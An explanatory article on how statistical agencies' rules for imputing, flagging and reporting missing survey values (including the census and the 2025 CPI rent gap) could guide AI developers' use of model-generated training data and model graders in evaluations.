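# What statistical agencies' rules on imputed data teach about using model-generated data to train and evaluate AI

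## What is imputation, and where does AI development do something like it?

Imputation means filling in a missing or rejected value in a data set with one produced by a rule or a statistical model. Government statistical agencies do this routinely, because no large survey gets every answer. People decline to state their income, firms leave lines of a form blank, and price collectors find the shop shut. Agencies still have to publish the unemployment rate or price index on schedule, so part of what they publish is based on values that nobody reported. They have written rules about when imputation is acceptable and what they must tell readers about it.

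AI developers now do something that looks like imputation, on a much larger scale. They train and test models on text, labels, scores and questions generated by another model, where they would otherwise need material from people. This material counts as model-generated data when the developer uses it as if someone had collected it. An observed value is one that comes from a respondent, a record or a human rater.

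### Gaps, and what happens if nobody fills them

Survey statisticians distinguish unit nonresponse, in which a sampled person or firm returns nothing, from item nonresponse, in which a respondent leaves a particular question blank. Agencies mostly handle unit nonresponse by weighting, which makes each respondent count for a little more to represent those who never answered, and they impute the missing answers when the nonresponse is limited to particular items.

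Weighting and imputation are not sharply separate. The National Academies' *Reengineering the Census Bureau's Annual Economic Surveys* (2018), an expert panel's report, describes giving heavier weights to the firms that responded as an implicit way of imputing the missing ones. Whether a gap counts as a missing respondent or a missing answer is also partly the researchers' choice. In *Item non-response imputation in the Korea National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey*, researchers counted participants who missed a particular medical test as unit nonrespondents and imputed only the remaining blanks.

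Leaving a gap alone sounds like the cautious option, but it carries an assumption of its own. Take five workers, one of whom did not give a wage this year:

| Worker | Trade | Years of experience | Hourly wage last year | Hourly wage this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Cook | 2 | $17 | $18 |
| Ben | Cook | 6 | $20 | $22 |
| Carla | Electrician | 5 | $28 | $30 |
| Dev | Electrician | 9 | $35 | $38 |
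| Eli | Electrician | 8 | $33 | missing |

Suppose an analyst wants the total wage bill for an hour when all five are working. The four known wages add up to $108, but using that as the total treats Eli's wage as zero. Their average, $27, is the right average for all five only if Eli also earns $27, which seems low for an electrician with eight years' experience.

The US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) states in an appendix to its *Statistical Standards* that once an item has gaps, every analysis of it involves an imputation, and the analyst can only choose whether to make it explicit. It gives the example of a 1991 study of recent college graduates. About 16.4 percent of the graduates did not respond, but their colleges had records on them. These showed that 7.79 percent of the nonrespondents had majored in education, compared with 10.54 percent of the respondents. An estimate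 from respondents alone is therefore about half a percentage point too high. This bias is small, but because the sample was large, NCES put it at 148 percent of the standard error (the typical size of the random error from sampling). That is enough to raise the chance of rejecting a true hypothesis from the usual 5 percent to about 32 percent.

### Ways to fill the gap

The crudest method, mean imputation, gives Eli the average of the observed wages, $27. This leaves the group average unchanged but shrinks the spread of wages, because every filled value lands in the middle. The National Academies panel cites research on the 2002 and 2007 US manufacturing censuses, where values filled in with means varied much less than the reported ones. A finer version takes the average within a narrow group, or cell. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which compiles the US Consumer Price Index, fills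 some uncollected prices from the prices it did collect for the same item in the same area, which BLS's *Imputation* calls "home cell imputation". Eli's cell would be the electricians, and his imputed wage would be $34.

A hot deck copies a real value from a donor, a similar record in the same data set. According to *Multiple imputation methods*, a case study of gold prices, the name dates from the days of punched cards, when the "hot" stack was the one in use. If the imputer matches Eli on trade first and experience second, the donor is Dev and Eli's imputed wage is $38. Real applications match on more characteristics. In *Sex-dependent predictors of binge drinking among males and females in North Dakota*, 16 percent of respondents had not reported their income. The researchers drew donors at random, in proportion to their survey weights, from people with the same education, age, race and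 drinking status in counties with similar household incomes. A cold deck takes donors from a different data set. It is much rarer because a suitable outside source is hard to find.

Regression imputation fits an equation to the complete records and reads the missing value off it. For the four known wages, ordinary least squares gives

wage = 14 + 1.5 × years of experience + 9.5 if the worker is an electrician,

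which puts Eli at $35.50. The equation misses each of the four known wages by a dollar, yet Eli's imputed wage sits exactly on it. Fill in thousands of records like that and the data look tidier than the world they describe. The usual remedy is to add a random error to each prediction. Dumelle, Trangucci and colleagues (2025), in *Missing data in ecology*, work through both versions on a small table of wetland measurements and conclude that the noisy version tends to perform much better, odd as that seems at first.

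Carry-forward imputation reuses the last collected value, so Eli gets $33 again, which assumes no raise. BLS does this with some prices. The Census Bureau's retail and wholesale surveys often use a more careful version, which multiplies the old value by a growth ratio from related data. The other four workers' total rose from $100 to $108, so this method would give Eli $33 × 1.08, or $35.64.

Leaving the refinements aside, Eli earns $27, $33, $35.50 or $38, depending on a decision the imputer made, and the average wage of the five runs from $27.00 to $29.20. A single filled-in number hides that range. Multiple imputation is a way to keep it visible, and Murray (2018), in *Multiple Imputation*, notes that statisticians first developed it for agencies that release completed data to outside users. The agency fills each gap several times with different plausible draws, and the analyst runs the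 same calculation on every completed copy. With M copies, the variance of the final estimate is

T = U + (1 + 1/M) × B,

where U is the average ordinary sampling variance and B is the variance of the estimates between copies. If three draws put Eli at $33.50, $35.50 and $37.50, the group averages are $28.30, $28.70 and $29.10. B is then 0.16, and the missing wage adds about 0.21 to the variance. Murray stresses that the draws have to reflect doubt about the imputation model as well as doubt about the individual value. Otherwise the error bars come out too narrow.

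### Why the value is missing

Whether these methods give a good answer depends mostly on why Eli's wage is blank. Statisticians distinguish three assumptions about the reason. In the notation used here, Y stands for all the values, split into the observed part Yobs and the missing part Ymis, and R stands for the pattern of which cells are blank.

Data are missing completely at random when the chance that a value is missing does not depend on any of the values, so Pr(R | Y) = Pr(R). For example, a clerk might lose one form in fifty at random, including Eli's. The complete records are then a fair sample, and dropping the incomplete ones reduces precision without adding bias.

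Data are called "missing at random", somewhat misleadingly, when the chance that a value is missing depends only on values the data set records: Pr(R | Y) = Pr(R | Yobs). Suppose electricians earn more than cooks and skip the wage question more often, but within each trade, skipping is unrelated to pay. The average wage among respondents is then too low because too few of them are electricians. Imputing each missing wage from respondents in the same trade can correct this.

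Data are missing not at random when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for all the recorded data. For example, the best-paid electricians may be the ones who refuse to report their pay. If Eli makes $50 an hour and refuses for that reason, none of the methods above produces an estimate close to his actual wage. A hot deck, for instance, never produces a value higher than the highest one reported.

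Dumelle and colleagues write that it is hard if not impossible to tell these situations apart using the data alone, so the imputer has to argue from knowledge of how the gap arose. They add a case in which imputing makes no sense. A wetland with no surface water has no water chemistry, so even a better survey could not have found a value to fill the blank.

A value can also be missing because somebody decided not to collect it. In what Dumelle and colleagues call double sampling, researchers record variables that cost little to collect for everyone in a sample, and expensive ones only for a random subsample. Many gaps in AI data resemble this. For example, a pair of chatbot answers may have no human comparison because the developer never asked for one, not because someone refused. In principle, developers are in a better position than agencies, because if they randomly choose which cases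 people label, they know the rest are missing completely at random, but in practice they often choose some other way.

### Where developers use model-generated data

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text by training on trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words). *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model from the Russian technology company Yandex, divides the training text into three kinds. Natural data include web pages, books and code. Semi-synthetic data include reworked web pages and generated solutions to existing problems. In the fully synthetic data, models wrote both the tasks and the solutions from scratch.

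The data firm DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of text for Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model from the US company Arcee AI, according to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026). About 6.5 trillion came from rephrasing web documents, for instance by turning a page into questions and answers or rewriting it in a teacher's tone. The full mix held 20 trillion tokens, of which the model trained on 17 trillion. If all the generated text went into the mix, it made up roughly 40% of the total.

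Open data sets of this kind also exist. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) introduces FinePhrase, 486 billion tokens of rephrased web text. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a pretraining corpus of only synthetic text, built from 50,000 Wikipedia articles.

After pretraining, a model is fine-tuned on worked examples of the behaviour its developer wants. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) documents about 370,000 conversations that show a model how to work at a computer's command line. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 generated the commands in these conversations, but they ran on a live system, so the output it read back was real.

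The same report describes about 135,000 safety examples. NVIDIA started with 45,000 English examples with model-written responses and used software to translate them into six languages and back into English. It discarded any example whose meaning changed too much in translation, which removed 10 to 15 percent per language. The procedure resembles the checks that agency staff run on survey forms to find inconsistent answers.

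Preference labels are closer to survey data. A rater looks at two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which then scores a chatbot's answers during training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) assembled 40 million of these pairs and trained on 26 million. People took part only in the first of two stages, which covered roughly a million pairs. They supplied "gold" labels, and language models supplied "silver" ones. For each pair that needed a silver label, the pipeline looked up similar pairs that people had already judged and showed them to the models as examples. This closely resembles finding donors for a hot deck, except that the models' label could differ from the donor's.

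Two details complicate the parallel. The pipeline selected new pairs that resembled the reward model's mistakes, so the labelled cases were not a random sample. The human annotators could also consult search engines and language models, as long as they made the final judgment themselves, so the gold labels were not quite purely observed data.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) relates AI labels to human labels in terms a survey statistician would recognise. Let g be the probability that people prefer the first answer to the second, and g̃ the probability that the AI evaluator does. The AI labels are biased whenever g̃ differs from g, so human preference is the standard by definition. Some developers also write down what the model should prefer. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses its constitution,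 a public statement of the values it wants its Claude models to hold, to generate synthetic training data and to rank responses during training.

Models also generate test material, though this use is smaller and less visible. The Yandex team tested how easily irrelevant documents distract a model. It put four generated question-and-answer pairs before each factual question as a demonstration, then compared accuracy with and without added documents that did not contain the answer. The added documents cut scores by 30 to 40 percent, but by only 10 percent after the team trained the model on examples with irrelevant context. In this test, only the demonstrations were generated. Generating whole questions takes little more work. For a training set, NVIDIA had a model extract factual statements from Wikipedia articles and then turn each one into a short-answer or multiple-choice question. Any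 extraction errors would carry over into the answer key of a benchmark written this way.

Developers also use models to score outputs, for training or for evaluation. Such a model is called a model grader, or in many papers an "LLM judge". *RightDiff* (2026) shows that the training data for these graders can also come from a model. A large Qwen model compared two answers, wrote a rubric without seeing them, applied it point by point, and chose a winner. The researchers discarded every case in which the winner contradicted the existing preference label or a quotation from the answers was not word for word. About 109,000 pairs remained. The preference labels came from data sets that use rule-based filters, human verification or, for code, deliberately planted bugs.

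Finally, a researcher can give a model a person's profile and have it fill in a questionnaire in that person's place. This use is the closest to what a census office does when a household does not respond. Model developers do something similar when they simulate users. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA generated conversations about using software tools in a six-stage, fully synthetic pipeline in which a model also played the customer. NVIDIA uses these simulated customers to train an assistant, not to estimate what a real population thinks.

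The table pairs each use with the agency practice it most resembles. Some matches are loose, especially the one for text written from scratch, which, like the dry wetland, has no hidden true value for the model to get wrong.

| AI use | Nearest agency practice | What plays the part of the observed value |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Regression or ratio imputation from a related record | The source document; nothing, for text written from scratch |
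| Fine-tuning examples | Cold deck, with values from an outside source | A demonstration written by a person |
| Preference labels | Hot deck | A human rater's choice between the two answers |
| Benchmark questions | Truth deck: records with known values, hidden to test an imputation method | The answer in a source document or from a human expert |
| Grading | Regression imputation of a missing score | A human rater's score, or the result of a proof checker or a program's tests |
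| Simulated survey respondents | Imputation of a whole nonresponding unit | The answers of a real person |

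## When may an imputed value enter a published statistic?

Once an agency has imputed Eli's wage, it has to decide whether the average for the five workers is good enough to publish. The main US rules are in two documents, one for the whole government and one for the Census Bureau. Both start with how much of the data is observed, but they let an agency publish a statistic with many gaps if it can show that the gaps do little harm.

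### The government-wide rules

The *Standards and Guidelines for Statistical Surveys* (2006), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), apply to every federal survey and census. They contain 20 standards that agencies must follow, each with guidelines that OMB describes as best practices. The standards are quite general. They require agencies to measure, adjust for and report nonresponse, and to calculate and publish the error of their estimates. The numbers and tests below all come from the guidelines, so an agency can depart from them more easily.

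If fewer than 80 percent of the sampled people or firms respond, the agency should analyse the nonresponse bias (guideline 3.2.9). For a single question the line is 70 percent, and below it the agency should check whether the answers are missing at random (3.2.10). OMB gives a formula for the bias of an average taken from respondents alone:

bias = (nonrespondents ÷ sample size) × (respondents' average − nonrespondents' average)

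For the college graduates in the NCES example, this is 0.164 × (10.54 − 7.79), or 0.45 percentage points. A survey with much more nonresponse would have no bias if nonrespondents resembled respondents. The value for nonrespondents is usually the hardest part to find, because most agencies have nothing like NCES's college records for what they want to measure. OMB suggests comparing respondents with nonrespondents on whatever the sampling list records about both, or with outside figures for the population. When response is low, an agency can also draw a random subsample of the nonrespondents and try harder to reach them.

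A response rate below 80 or 70 percent leads to an investigation but doesn't by itself bar publication. If the answers turn out not to be missing at random, the agency should consider the size of the potential bias when deciding whether to publish the item (3.2.11).

Guideline 4.1.4 covers any model an agency uses to produce estimates, which would plausibly include an imputation model that supplies much of a total. The agency should test how the output responds when key inputs change, compare the results with independent sources, and confirm that the same inputs give similar results each time. The regression that put Eli's wage at $35.50 does badly on the first test because it was fitted to only two electricians, so each one strongly affects the result. Eli's imputed wage falls to $33 if the model is refitted without Dev, and rises to $37 if it is refitted without Carla instead. For the second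 test, the agency would need something like Eli's tax record. A regression passes the third test easily, but a hot deck that draws donors at random can give a different wage on every run.

Under guideline 4.1.5, an agency should decide, before it produces estimates, how much error would make them unfit to publish, counting nonsampling error as well as sampling error. Its standing policies should also state when it will withhold information (7.1.7). Setting the limit first makes sense because anyone who has already seen a result they like has a reason to accept its error. OMB leaves each agency to set its own limits.

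### The Census Bureau's thresholds

The Census Bureau's *Statistical Quality Standard F1* does give numbers. It defines "serious data quality issues" that restrict how the Bureau may release a product. One concerns sampling error, and applies when the standard error exceeds 30 percent of the estimate for most of the key estimates. The main thresholds for nonresponse and coverage are:

| Measure | Serious issue if below |
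|---|---|
| Unit response rate | 60 percent |
| Response rate on a key item | 70 percent |
| Coverage ratio (how much of a population group the survey accounts for) | 70 percent |
| The three rates multiplied together | 50 percent |

A survey that is mediocre on all three measures can fail on the combined rate. One with 75 percent unit response, 80 percent item response and 80 percent coverage passes the first three tests but fails the fourth, because the product of the three rates is 48 percent.

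What happens next depends on the product. For a regular publication, the program manager must obtain a waiver. The publication must then identify the affected estimates, give the response or coverage rates in a table, and explain how the problem might affect the data. For an irregular product, such as a custom table, the Bureau may release the data to the public only on request or in work about data quality. Anything it releases on request must carry a disclaimer recommending the data "only for research or evaluation purposes" and not for statements about the population or economy. The rules are stricter for a one-off table than for a series that many people use, presumably because the Bureau doesn't want a regular series to stop. With a waiver, somebody at least has to take responsibility for the decision.

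According to a note to the standard, the thresholds exist because low response often goes with bias, and they don't apply if studies show that the bias is acceptable or that the steps taken against it work. In principle, then, the Bureau can release results from a survey with 40 percent response without restrictions if it has good evidence that its adjustments work. But F1 sets no numerical limit on acceptable bias, so much depends on the judgment of whoever does the study.

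Neither text has changed much. The Office of Management and Budget added a supplement, *Statistical Policy Directive No. 2* (2016), on interviews for testing survey questions, but the National Academies' *Principles and Practices for a Federal Statistical Agency* (2025) still lists the main document under its 2006 date. The main document is missing, without explanation, from *Laws, Policies, and Guidance Relevant to the U.S. Federal Statistical System*, an official online list that includes several other directives. The Census Bureau still treats the 2006 text as current, citing it as the source of the Bureau's requirements in the introduction to its *Statistical Quality Standards*, revised in May 2026. The Bureau first issued its own standards in 2010, and the current F1 dates from December 2021.

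### Imputing people in the census

Most imputation fills in a fact about a person or firm the agency knows exists. In the census, the Bureau also imputes people. The Constitution requires an "actual Enumeration" every ten years to divide House seats among the states, so imputed people can in principle move a seat from one state to another.

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Frequently Asked Questions*, from a coalition of US civil rights groups, describes the Census Bureau's procedure. The Bureau first asks a household to respond, then visits, looks for government records such as tax returns, and asks a neighbour or landlord. If all of that fails, it uses count imputation, which copies the occupancy status and number of residents from a nearby address with similar characteristics. This is a hot deck in which the donor is usually a close neighbour. The Bureau has used count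 imputation in every census since 1960. The main argument for it is that leaving an address blank would count nobody there, when there is usually evidence that somebody lives at the address.

Utah challenged the practice after the 2000 census, when it narrowly missed a House seat that went to North Carolina. In *Utah v. Evans* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld it. According to the Department of Justice's *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*, a 2026 filing in a later case, the Court held that the Constitution allows limited imputation after the Bureau has exhausted its efforts to reach each person. The Court also noted that the count would be far less accurate without imputation, but said it was not dealing with a census in which statistical methods replace the effort to reach households. Justices Thomas and Kennedy disagreed and took "actual Enumeration" to mean a count without any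 estimation.

Those conditions were harder to meet in the 2020 census. The count imputation rate rose from 0.4 percent in 2010 to 0.9 percent, according to the Leadership Conference. The Bureau also imputed residents of group quarters, such as dormitories, nursing homes and prisons, for the first time. The pandemic had sent students home and kept census takers out of many facilities. Copying the nearest neighbour makes little sense for a prison, so the Bureau used other information, such as the number of residents a facility had said it expected, its maximum capacity, data from other surveys, or figures from similar facilities. Maximum capacity seems the weakest of these, because a half-empty dormitory has the same capacity as a full one.

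In September 2025, two Florida Republican groups and their presidents sued to challenge the group quarters imputation and differential privacy, a method of protecting confidentiality by adding noise to the data, according to Loyola Law School's online case file, *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*. Congressman Byron Donalds joined the plaintiffs later. A three-judge federal court dismissed the case in February 2026 because they had sued too late. The plaintiffs then filed a new complaint that attacked the Bureau's statistical methods more broadly. In July a divided court dismissed that complaint, mainly because the plaintiffs lacked standing. They filed a notice of appeal to the Supreme Court three days later, and in October the Justice Department asked the Court to affirm the dismissal. The lower court's rulings don't settle whether imputing people in group quarters is constitutional.

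The University of South Florida College Republicans' *Jurisdictional Statement* (2026), which sets out the plaintiffs' appeal, objects that the Bureau added at least 10.9 million people, or 3.4 percent of the population, by "whole-person imputation". This share is much larger than 0.9 percent, but it covers every census record for which the Bureau imputed all of a person's characteristics. It can include people in households whose size the Bureau knew, so it is not a count of people whose existence was in doubt.

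The plaintiffs also point to the Bureau's follow-up survey, which found significant miscounts in 14 states after 2020 and in none after 2010. It put Florida's undercount at 3.48 percent, about 760,000 people, and they say the state missed another House seat by 171,561. This is weak evidence against imputation, because imputation adds people to the count and a state's undercount might have been larger without it. The district court's opinion also cites the Bureau's finding that whole-person imputation had very little effect on its estimates of net error. It is harder to dismiss the plaintiffs' allegation that the Bureau cut back its fieldwork and told census takers not to knock on doors, then filled the gaps by inference. If that is true, the 2020 census was closer to the kind of case that *Utah v. Evans* did not decide.

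A National Academies panel's *Assessment of Basic and Long-Form-Sample Data* reports a comparison of 2000 census records with separate interviews of the same people. When neither value was imputed, the two sources disagreed 3 percent of the time on race or ethnicity, 4 percent on whether the household owned or rented, and 3 percent on age and sex group. When at least one value was imputed, they disagreed 12, 22 and 36 percent of the time, respectively. Errors in matching people could explain some of that gap, but the panel concluded that imputations for individuals were often inaccurate.

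The national distributions of age, sex, race and home ownership were nevertheless very similar in the two sources, because the Bureau imputed only a small share of the values. In some counties, however, it imputed ethnicity for as many as 35 percent of people. An imputed value may therefore be harmless in a national total but misleading in a county table, so it isn't enough to approve an imputation method once for every statistic that uses it.

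### The month without rents

Most of the US federal government shut down from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and BLS could not collect survey prices for the October consumer price index. This was a special problem for rents, because BLS divides its sample of rented homes into six panels and surveys each one only twice a year. It surveys the first panel in January and July, the second in February and August, and so on. The shutdown left it without October rents for the panel it surveys in April and October.

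Each month's panel thus shows how much rents changed over six months, and BLS needs a one-month change. It assumes that the change was spread evenly and takes the sixth root:

this month's index = last month's index × (panel's rents now ÷ panel's rents six months ago)^(1/6)

If a panel's rents are up 1.5 percent over six months, the ratio is 1.015, its sixth root is about 1.0025, and the index rises by 0.25 percent. (In practice BLS weights the rents and adjusts them for the ageing of the homes.)

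For October 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) used carry-forward imputation, copying the panel's April rents into October. This made the ratio of October to April rents exactly 1, so the rent index stayed at its September level of 438.212. According to the BLS's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*, the agency put a dash in its tables for October and computed 2025 annual averages for most series from eleven months. But it calculated November's index from the carried-forward October level, so the imputed rents affected the published levels from November until BLS surveyed the same panel again in April 2026.

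BLS knew that flat rents were unlikely, but it followed a documented procedure. Under that procedure, BLS estimates a missing rent from similar homes observed in the same month, and carries forward the last known rent only if it observed no such homes. It observed none in October. Collecting October's rents late was impractical because BLS would have had to survey two panels in two weeks with a questionnaire not designed to ask about the previous month.

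The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives three reasons for not replacing its existing procedure with an untested method. A last-minute judgment could have looked like manipulation. The agency had built and tested its computer systems for the existing procedure, and changing them would have delayed the November index and later ones. A change this large would also have required public notice and a comment period before adoption.

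In May 2026 Mark Bowman and Craig Brown of the Bureau of Labor Statistics published the results of several alternatives in *Counterfactual imputation approaches for the housing component of the October 2025 CPI*. The October figures below are index levels, and the last two columns show the 12-month percentage increase in rents.

| How October's rents are filled in | October index | March 2026 | April 2026 |
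|---|---|---|---|
| Carry forward April's rents (official method) | 438.212 | 2.56 | 2.79 |
| Use November's index change | 439.275 | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| Average September's and November's index changes | 439.361 | 2.83 | 2.80 |
| Use the same panel's average change since April 2021 | 440.133 | 3.01 | 2.79 |
| Assign each home a rise, a fall or no change at random, based on its history | 440.353 | 3.06 | 2.79 |
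| The same, with an adjustment for ageing homes | 440.536 | 3.11 | 2.79 |

The official figure for March was 0.25 to 0.55 percentage points below the alternatives. In April, when BLS surveyed the same homes again, all the figures were near 2.8 percent. Owners' equivalent rent, which estimates what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes, followed the same pattern. Its official 12-month increase was 3.09 percent in March, compared with 3.37 to 3.69 percent under the alternatives, and in April all the figures were within 0.01 percentage points of each other.

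It would be a mistake to read this as evidence that carry-forward was a good guess. Call the panel's rents A in April 2025 and B in April 2026, and let X be whatever BLS puts in for October. The panel affects the index twice, once in October and once in April, and its total effect is

(X ÷ A)^(1/6) × (B ÷ X)^(1/6) = (B ÷ A)^(1/6).

X cancels out, so almost any October value would have led to the same level in April, apart from small differences that Bowman and Brown attribute to changes in the sample, weights and ageing adjustments. The survey's design made the error temporary, and the choice of method affected only its size until then.

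April's data give a hint about which guess was closest. Under carry-forward, the panel's whole change over 12 months went into the April index, which rose by 0.49 percent in one month. If those homes' rents had risen at a steady pace all year, about half of that, 0.24 percent, belonged in October. Carry-forward, the official method, recorded no change for October. Using November's change gave 0.24 percent, almost exactly right on this assumption. The most elaborate method, which randomly assigned rises and falls, gave 0.49 or 0.53 percent, so it would have been too high by at least as much as carry-forward was too low. Bowman and Brown note that this method and the one based on the panel's average change both drew on years when rents rose faster. The comparison supports BLS's reluctance to adopt an alternative at short notice, though it doesn't prove that carry-forward was the best choice.

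That caution left users with 12-month rates that were too low for half a year, although one-month changes from November to March were unaffected. The return to the right level then looked like a real increase in inflation. Official 12-month rent inflation rose from 2.56 to 2.79 percent between March and April, while under every alternative it was flat or falling.

BLS departed from carry-forward when it estimated seasonal patterns. It needed an unbroken series, so it filled October with the geometric mean of the September and November index values and acknowledged that this was atypical. For the rent index itself, Bowman and Brown write that BLS may consider a better procedure for large interruptions. It seems best to change the rule before the next gap, while nobody knows whether that gap will push the index up or down.

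### A release rule for an AI evaluation

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 questions and wants to publish the score. People grade 100 randomly chosen answers, and a model grader scores the other 900. In the Census Bureau's terms, the item response rate is 10 percent. Any evaluation that relies mainly on a model grader would fall well below the 70 percent threshold, so copying that number would be pointless. The exemption is more useful. The developer could publish if it showed that the grader's bias was acceptable, and it would have to define "acceptable" before seeing the scores.

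Suppose that of the 100 answers, people pass 74 and the grader passes 80. The grader's pass rate is then 6 points too high, and if the other 900 answers are similar, the published score is too high by 0.9 × 6, or 5.4 points. Under a rule that allowed a bias of up to 2 points, the developer would have to correct the score or withhold it. The rule would also need to set the size of the human-labelled sample. If the grader passed eight answers that people failed and failed two that people passed, the 6-point gap would have a standard error of about 3 points, so 100 answers would be too few to tell whether the bias is under 2. Comparing two models is easier if the grader overstates both scores by the same amount, but the developer would have to check that too.

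The rule would name the main scores in advance and apply the limit to each separately because, as with the county tables, a grader that does well overall could do badly on answers in one language. OMB's tests for models carry over fairly directly. The developer would regrade the answers with a different grader and a reworded rubric, compare the grades with those from people or a verifier, and run the same grader twice. It would write down beforehand what counts as failing each test.

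It would also need a fixed sequence of steps for filling gaps, like the one BLS uses. Some runs will crash, and the grader will fail to score some answers. Counting a crashed run as a wrong answer is an imputation, much as it is to count an address that doesn't respond as empty. The developer might first rerun the task, then ask a person to grade it, and use a default only if both fail. If the default proved poor, the developer would keep it for that release, publish the alternatives alongside it, and change the rule before the next evaluation.

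In AI evaluation, carry-forward imputation means reusing the previous model's score on a test that nobody has run on the new model. If models are improving, the old score will tend to be too low, which is the same weakness BLS describes for periods of rising prices. On a test of dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, a score that is too low makes the new model look safer than it is. A careful rule would probably forbid carry-forward for such tests and require the developer to mark the result as missing.

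The rule would have to name someone who can grant exceptions, preferably from outside the team that built the model being tested. It would also list what must accompany a score released under an exception, including the share of grades assigned by a model. Scores that fail the rule and get no exception could still go to researchers who ask for them, with a warning not to use them for claims about what the tested model can do.

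Finally, the rule would set a date for collecting more observed values. The error in the rent index ended in April because BLS had already scheduled another survey of the same homes. A developer could commit to having people grade a fresh random sample within, say, three months, and to reissuing the score if it changed by more than a stated amount. OMB suggests such a threshold for corrections to official statistics, for example 1 percent of a national total or 5 percent of a regional one. If the developer found a serious problem before then, it would have to tell the public immediately under the Census Bureau's rule, even if it didn't yet understand the cause.

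## How are imputed values marked and reported?

If an agency publishes the average wage of the five workers with $35.64 filled in for Eli, readers should be able to find out that one of the five wages is imputed. The agency can mark Eli's record, attach a note to the average, or track how much it imputes from year to year. Agencies do all three to some extent. AI developers have begun to disclose model-generated data too, partly because laws in the European Union and California require it, but their disclosures are much less detailed.

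### On the record

Agencies mark imputed values mainly with a flag, a code stored beside each value that shows whether it was observed or imputed. NCES's *Data Editing and Imputation of Item Nonresponse* requires staff to clearly identify every imputed value in a data file. Under one of its guidelines, the flag should also identify the imputation method, and a blank is not a legitimate flag. A blank beside Eli's wage could mean either that he reported it or that nobody recorded where it came from.

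The Census Bureau's *Statistical Quality Standard C2* gives flags for imputed values and methods as an example of what staff procedures might cover, but does not require them. It does require staff to keep the documentation needed to replicate and evaluate the imputation, and to release it to outsiders on request unless the law or an administrative restriction prevents that.

The Bureau also recommends keeping the original value next to the edited or imputed one. Suppose Dev's form gave his hourly wage as $380 and a clerk, guessing at a missing decimal point, changed it to $38. Keeping both numbers in the file lets an analyst question the clerk's guess later instead of mistaking it for Dev's answer.

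Flags don't cover every method of filling a gap. C2 excludes weighting, so if the agency dropped Eli and counted Carla and Dev as one and a half electricians each, it would fill the same gap without flagging any records. Some data also fall between reported and imputed. For business surveys, C2 mentions rules on when outside data count as "equivalent-quality-to-reported-data", and a payroll record of Eli's wage might qualify.

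### On the statistic

Most readers never open the data file, so NCES also requires its staff to document the weighted proportion of imputed data for every published estimate. This can go in the technical notes, but an item with a response rate below 70 percent needs a footnote in the table itself. Items that NCES leaves unimputed need a footnote if their response rate is below 85 percent, and it must warn readers that nothing explicitly accounts for the missing data.

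The word "weighted" makes a difference. By simple count, four of the five workers reported a wage, so the response rate is 80 percent and no footnote is necessary. But if Eli's record represents 300 workers in the population and each of the others represents 100, Eli's imputed wage carries 43 percent of the weight in the overall average (300 of 700). The figure is 60 percent for electricians and zero for cooks. The imputation rate differs from one statistic to another, and a single rate for the whole survey would hide this.

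The Census Bureau publishes tables of imputation rates for the American Community Survey, its large annual household survey. According to Census Reporter's *Technical Tables*, they cover nearly every question at nearly every geographic level. Few people seem to use them. Census Reporter, a website that republishes the survey, says it includes the technical tables because keeping them is easier than leaving them out, and it asks anyone who uses them to get in touch.

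A flag beside the published number is harder to miss. When shops closed in spring 2020, Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, issued *Guidance on the compilation of the HICP* (2020) to tell national agencies how to fill the gaps in their consumer price indices. Eurostat's database would show a "u", for low reliability, next to the value of any index that was more than 50 percent imputed. Agencies would also publish the extent and method of imputation for each flagged index.

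Konijn (2021), in *Covid-19 and the Harmonized Index of Consumer Prices*, counted the flags for the euro area. There were 49 in March 2020, 942 in April, and 24 by September. The April flags covered 16.8 percent of all component indices, including 62.3 percent of those for restaurants and hotels but only 3.6 percent of those for food. Researchers could see from the flags that they needed to be careful with hotel prices but could use most food prices as usual.

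Eurostat's own worked example shows the weakness of a cutoff. A class of products has three parts with weights of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.2 percent of the total index. The agency has no prices for the largest part, so it assumes they rose by 1.39 percent, the combined increase for the other two, which makes the increase for the whole class 1.39 percent as well. Exactly half of the class's weight is imputed, but the flag requires more than 50 percent, so the class isn't flagged on that basis. Flagged indices also still count toward the totals above them, so a total can include many flagged parts without being flagged itself.

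### On the series

Readers need the same measure every month to see whether a statistic is getting worse. BLS publishes one, *Imputation source for the commodities and services price survey, percent*, for the part of its consumer price index that covers goods and services other than rent. The measure groups the imputed prices by source.

BLS prefers to fill in a missing price using the same item in the same area, called the home cell. If it can't, it uses a different cell. *Significant increase in the share of alternate estimation in the CPI* (2025), a chart from the investment firm Apollo, defines this as the same item in other areas or a related item in the same area. For Eli, that would mean using the wages of electricians in another city or of plumbers in his own.

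Different-cell imputation accounted for 9 percent of imputed prices in February 2025, 32 percent in July and 36 percent in August, according to Bloomberg Law's *BLS Leans More on Second-Best Option for Filling in CPI Blanks* (2025). The August share was then the highest in data going back to 2019. The share reached 40 percent in December and has stayed between 37 and 40 percent since. In October 2026 it was 38 percent.

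These are shares of the imputed prices, not of all prices. If BLS imputed 10 percent of all prices, 38 percent of those would be 3.8 percent of the total; if it imputed 30 percent, the figure would be 11.4 percent. The table doesn't give the overall rate, so it shows that the quality of the substitutes fell but not how much of the index depends on them. The title of Apollo's chart includes the phrase "share of alternate estimation in the CPI", which is easy to misread as a share of all prices.

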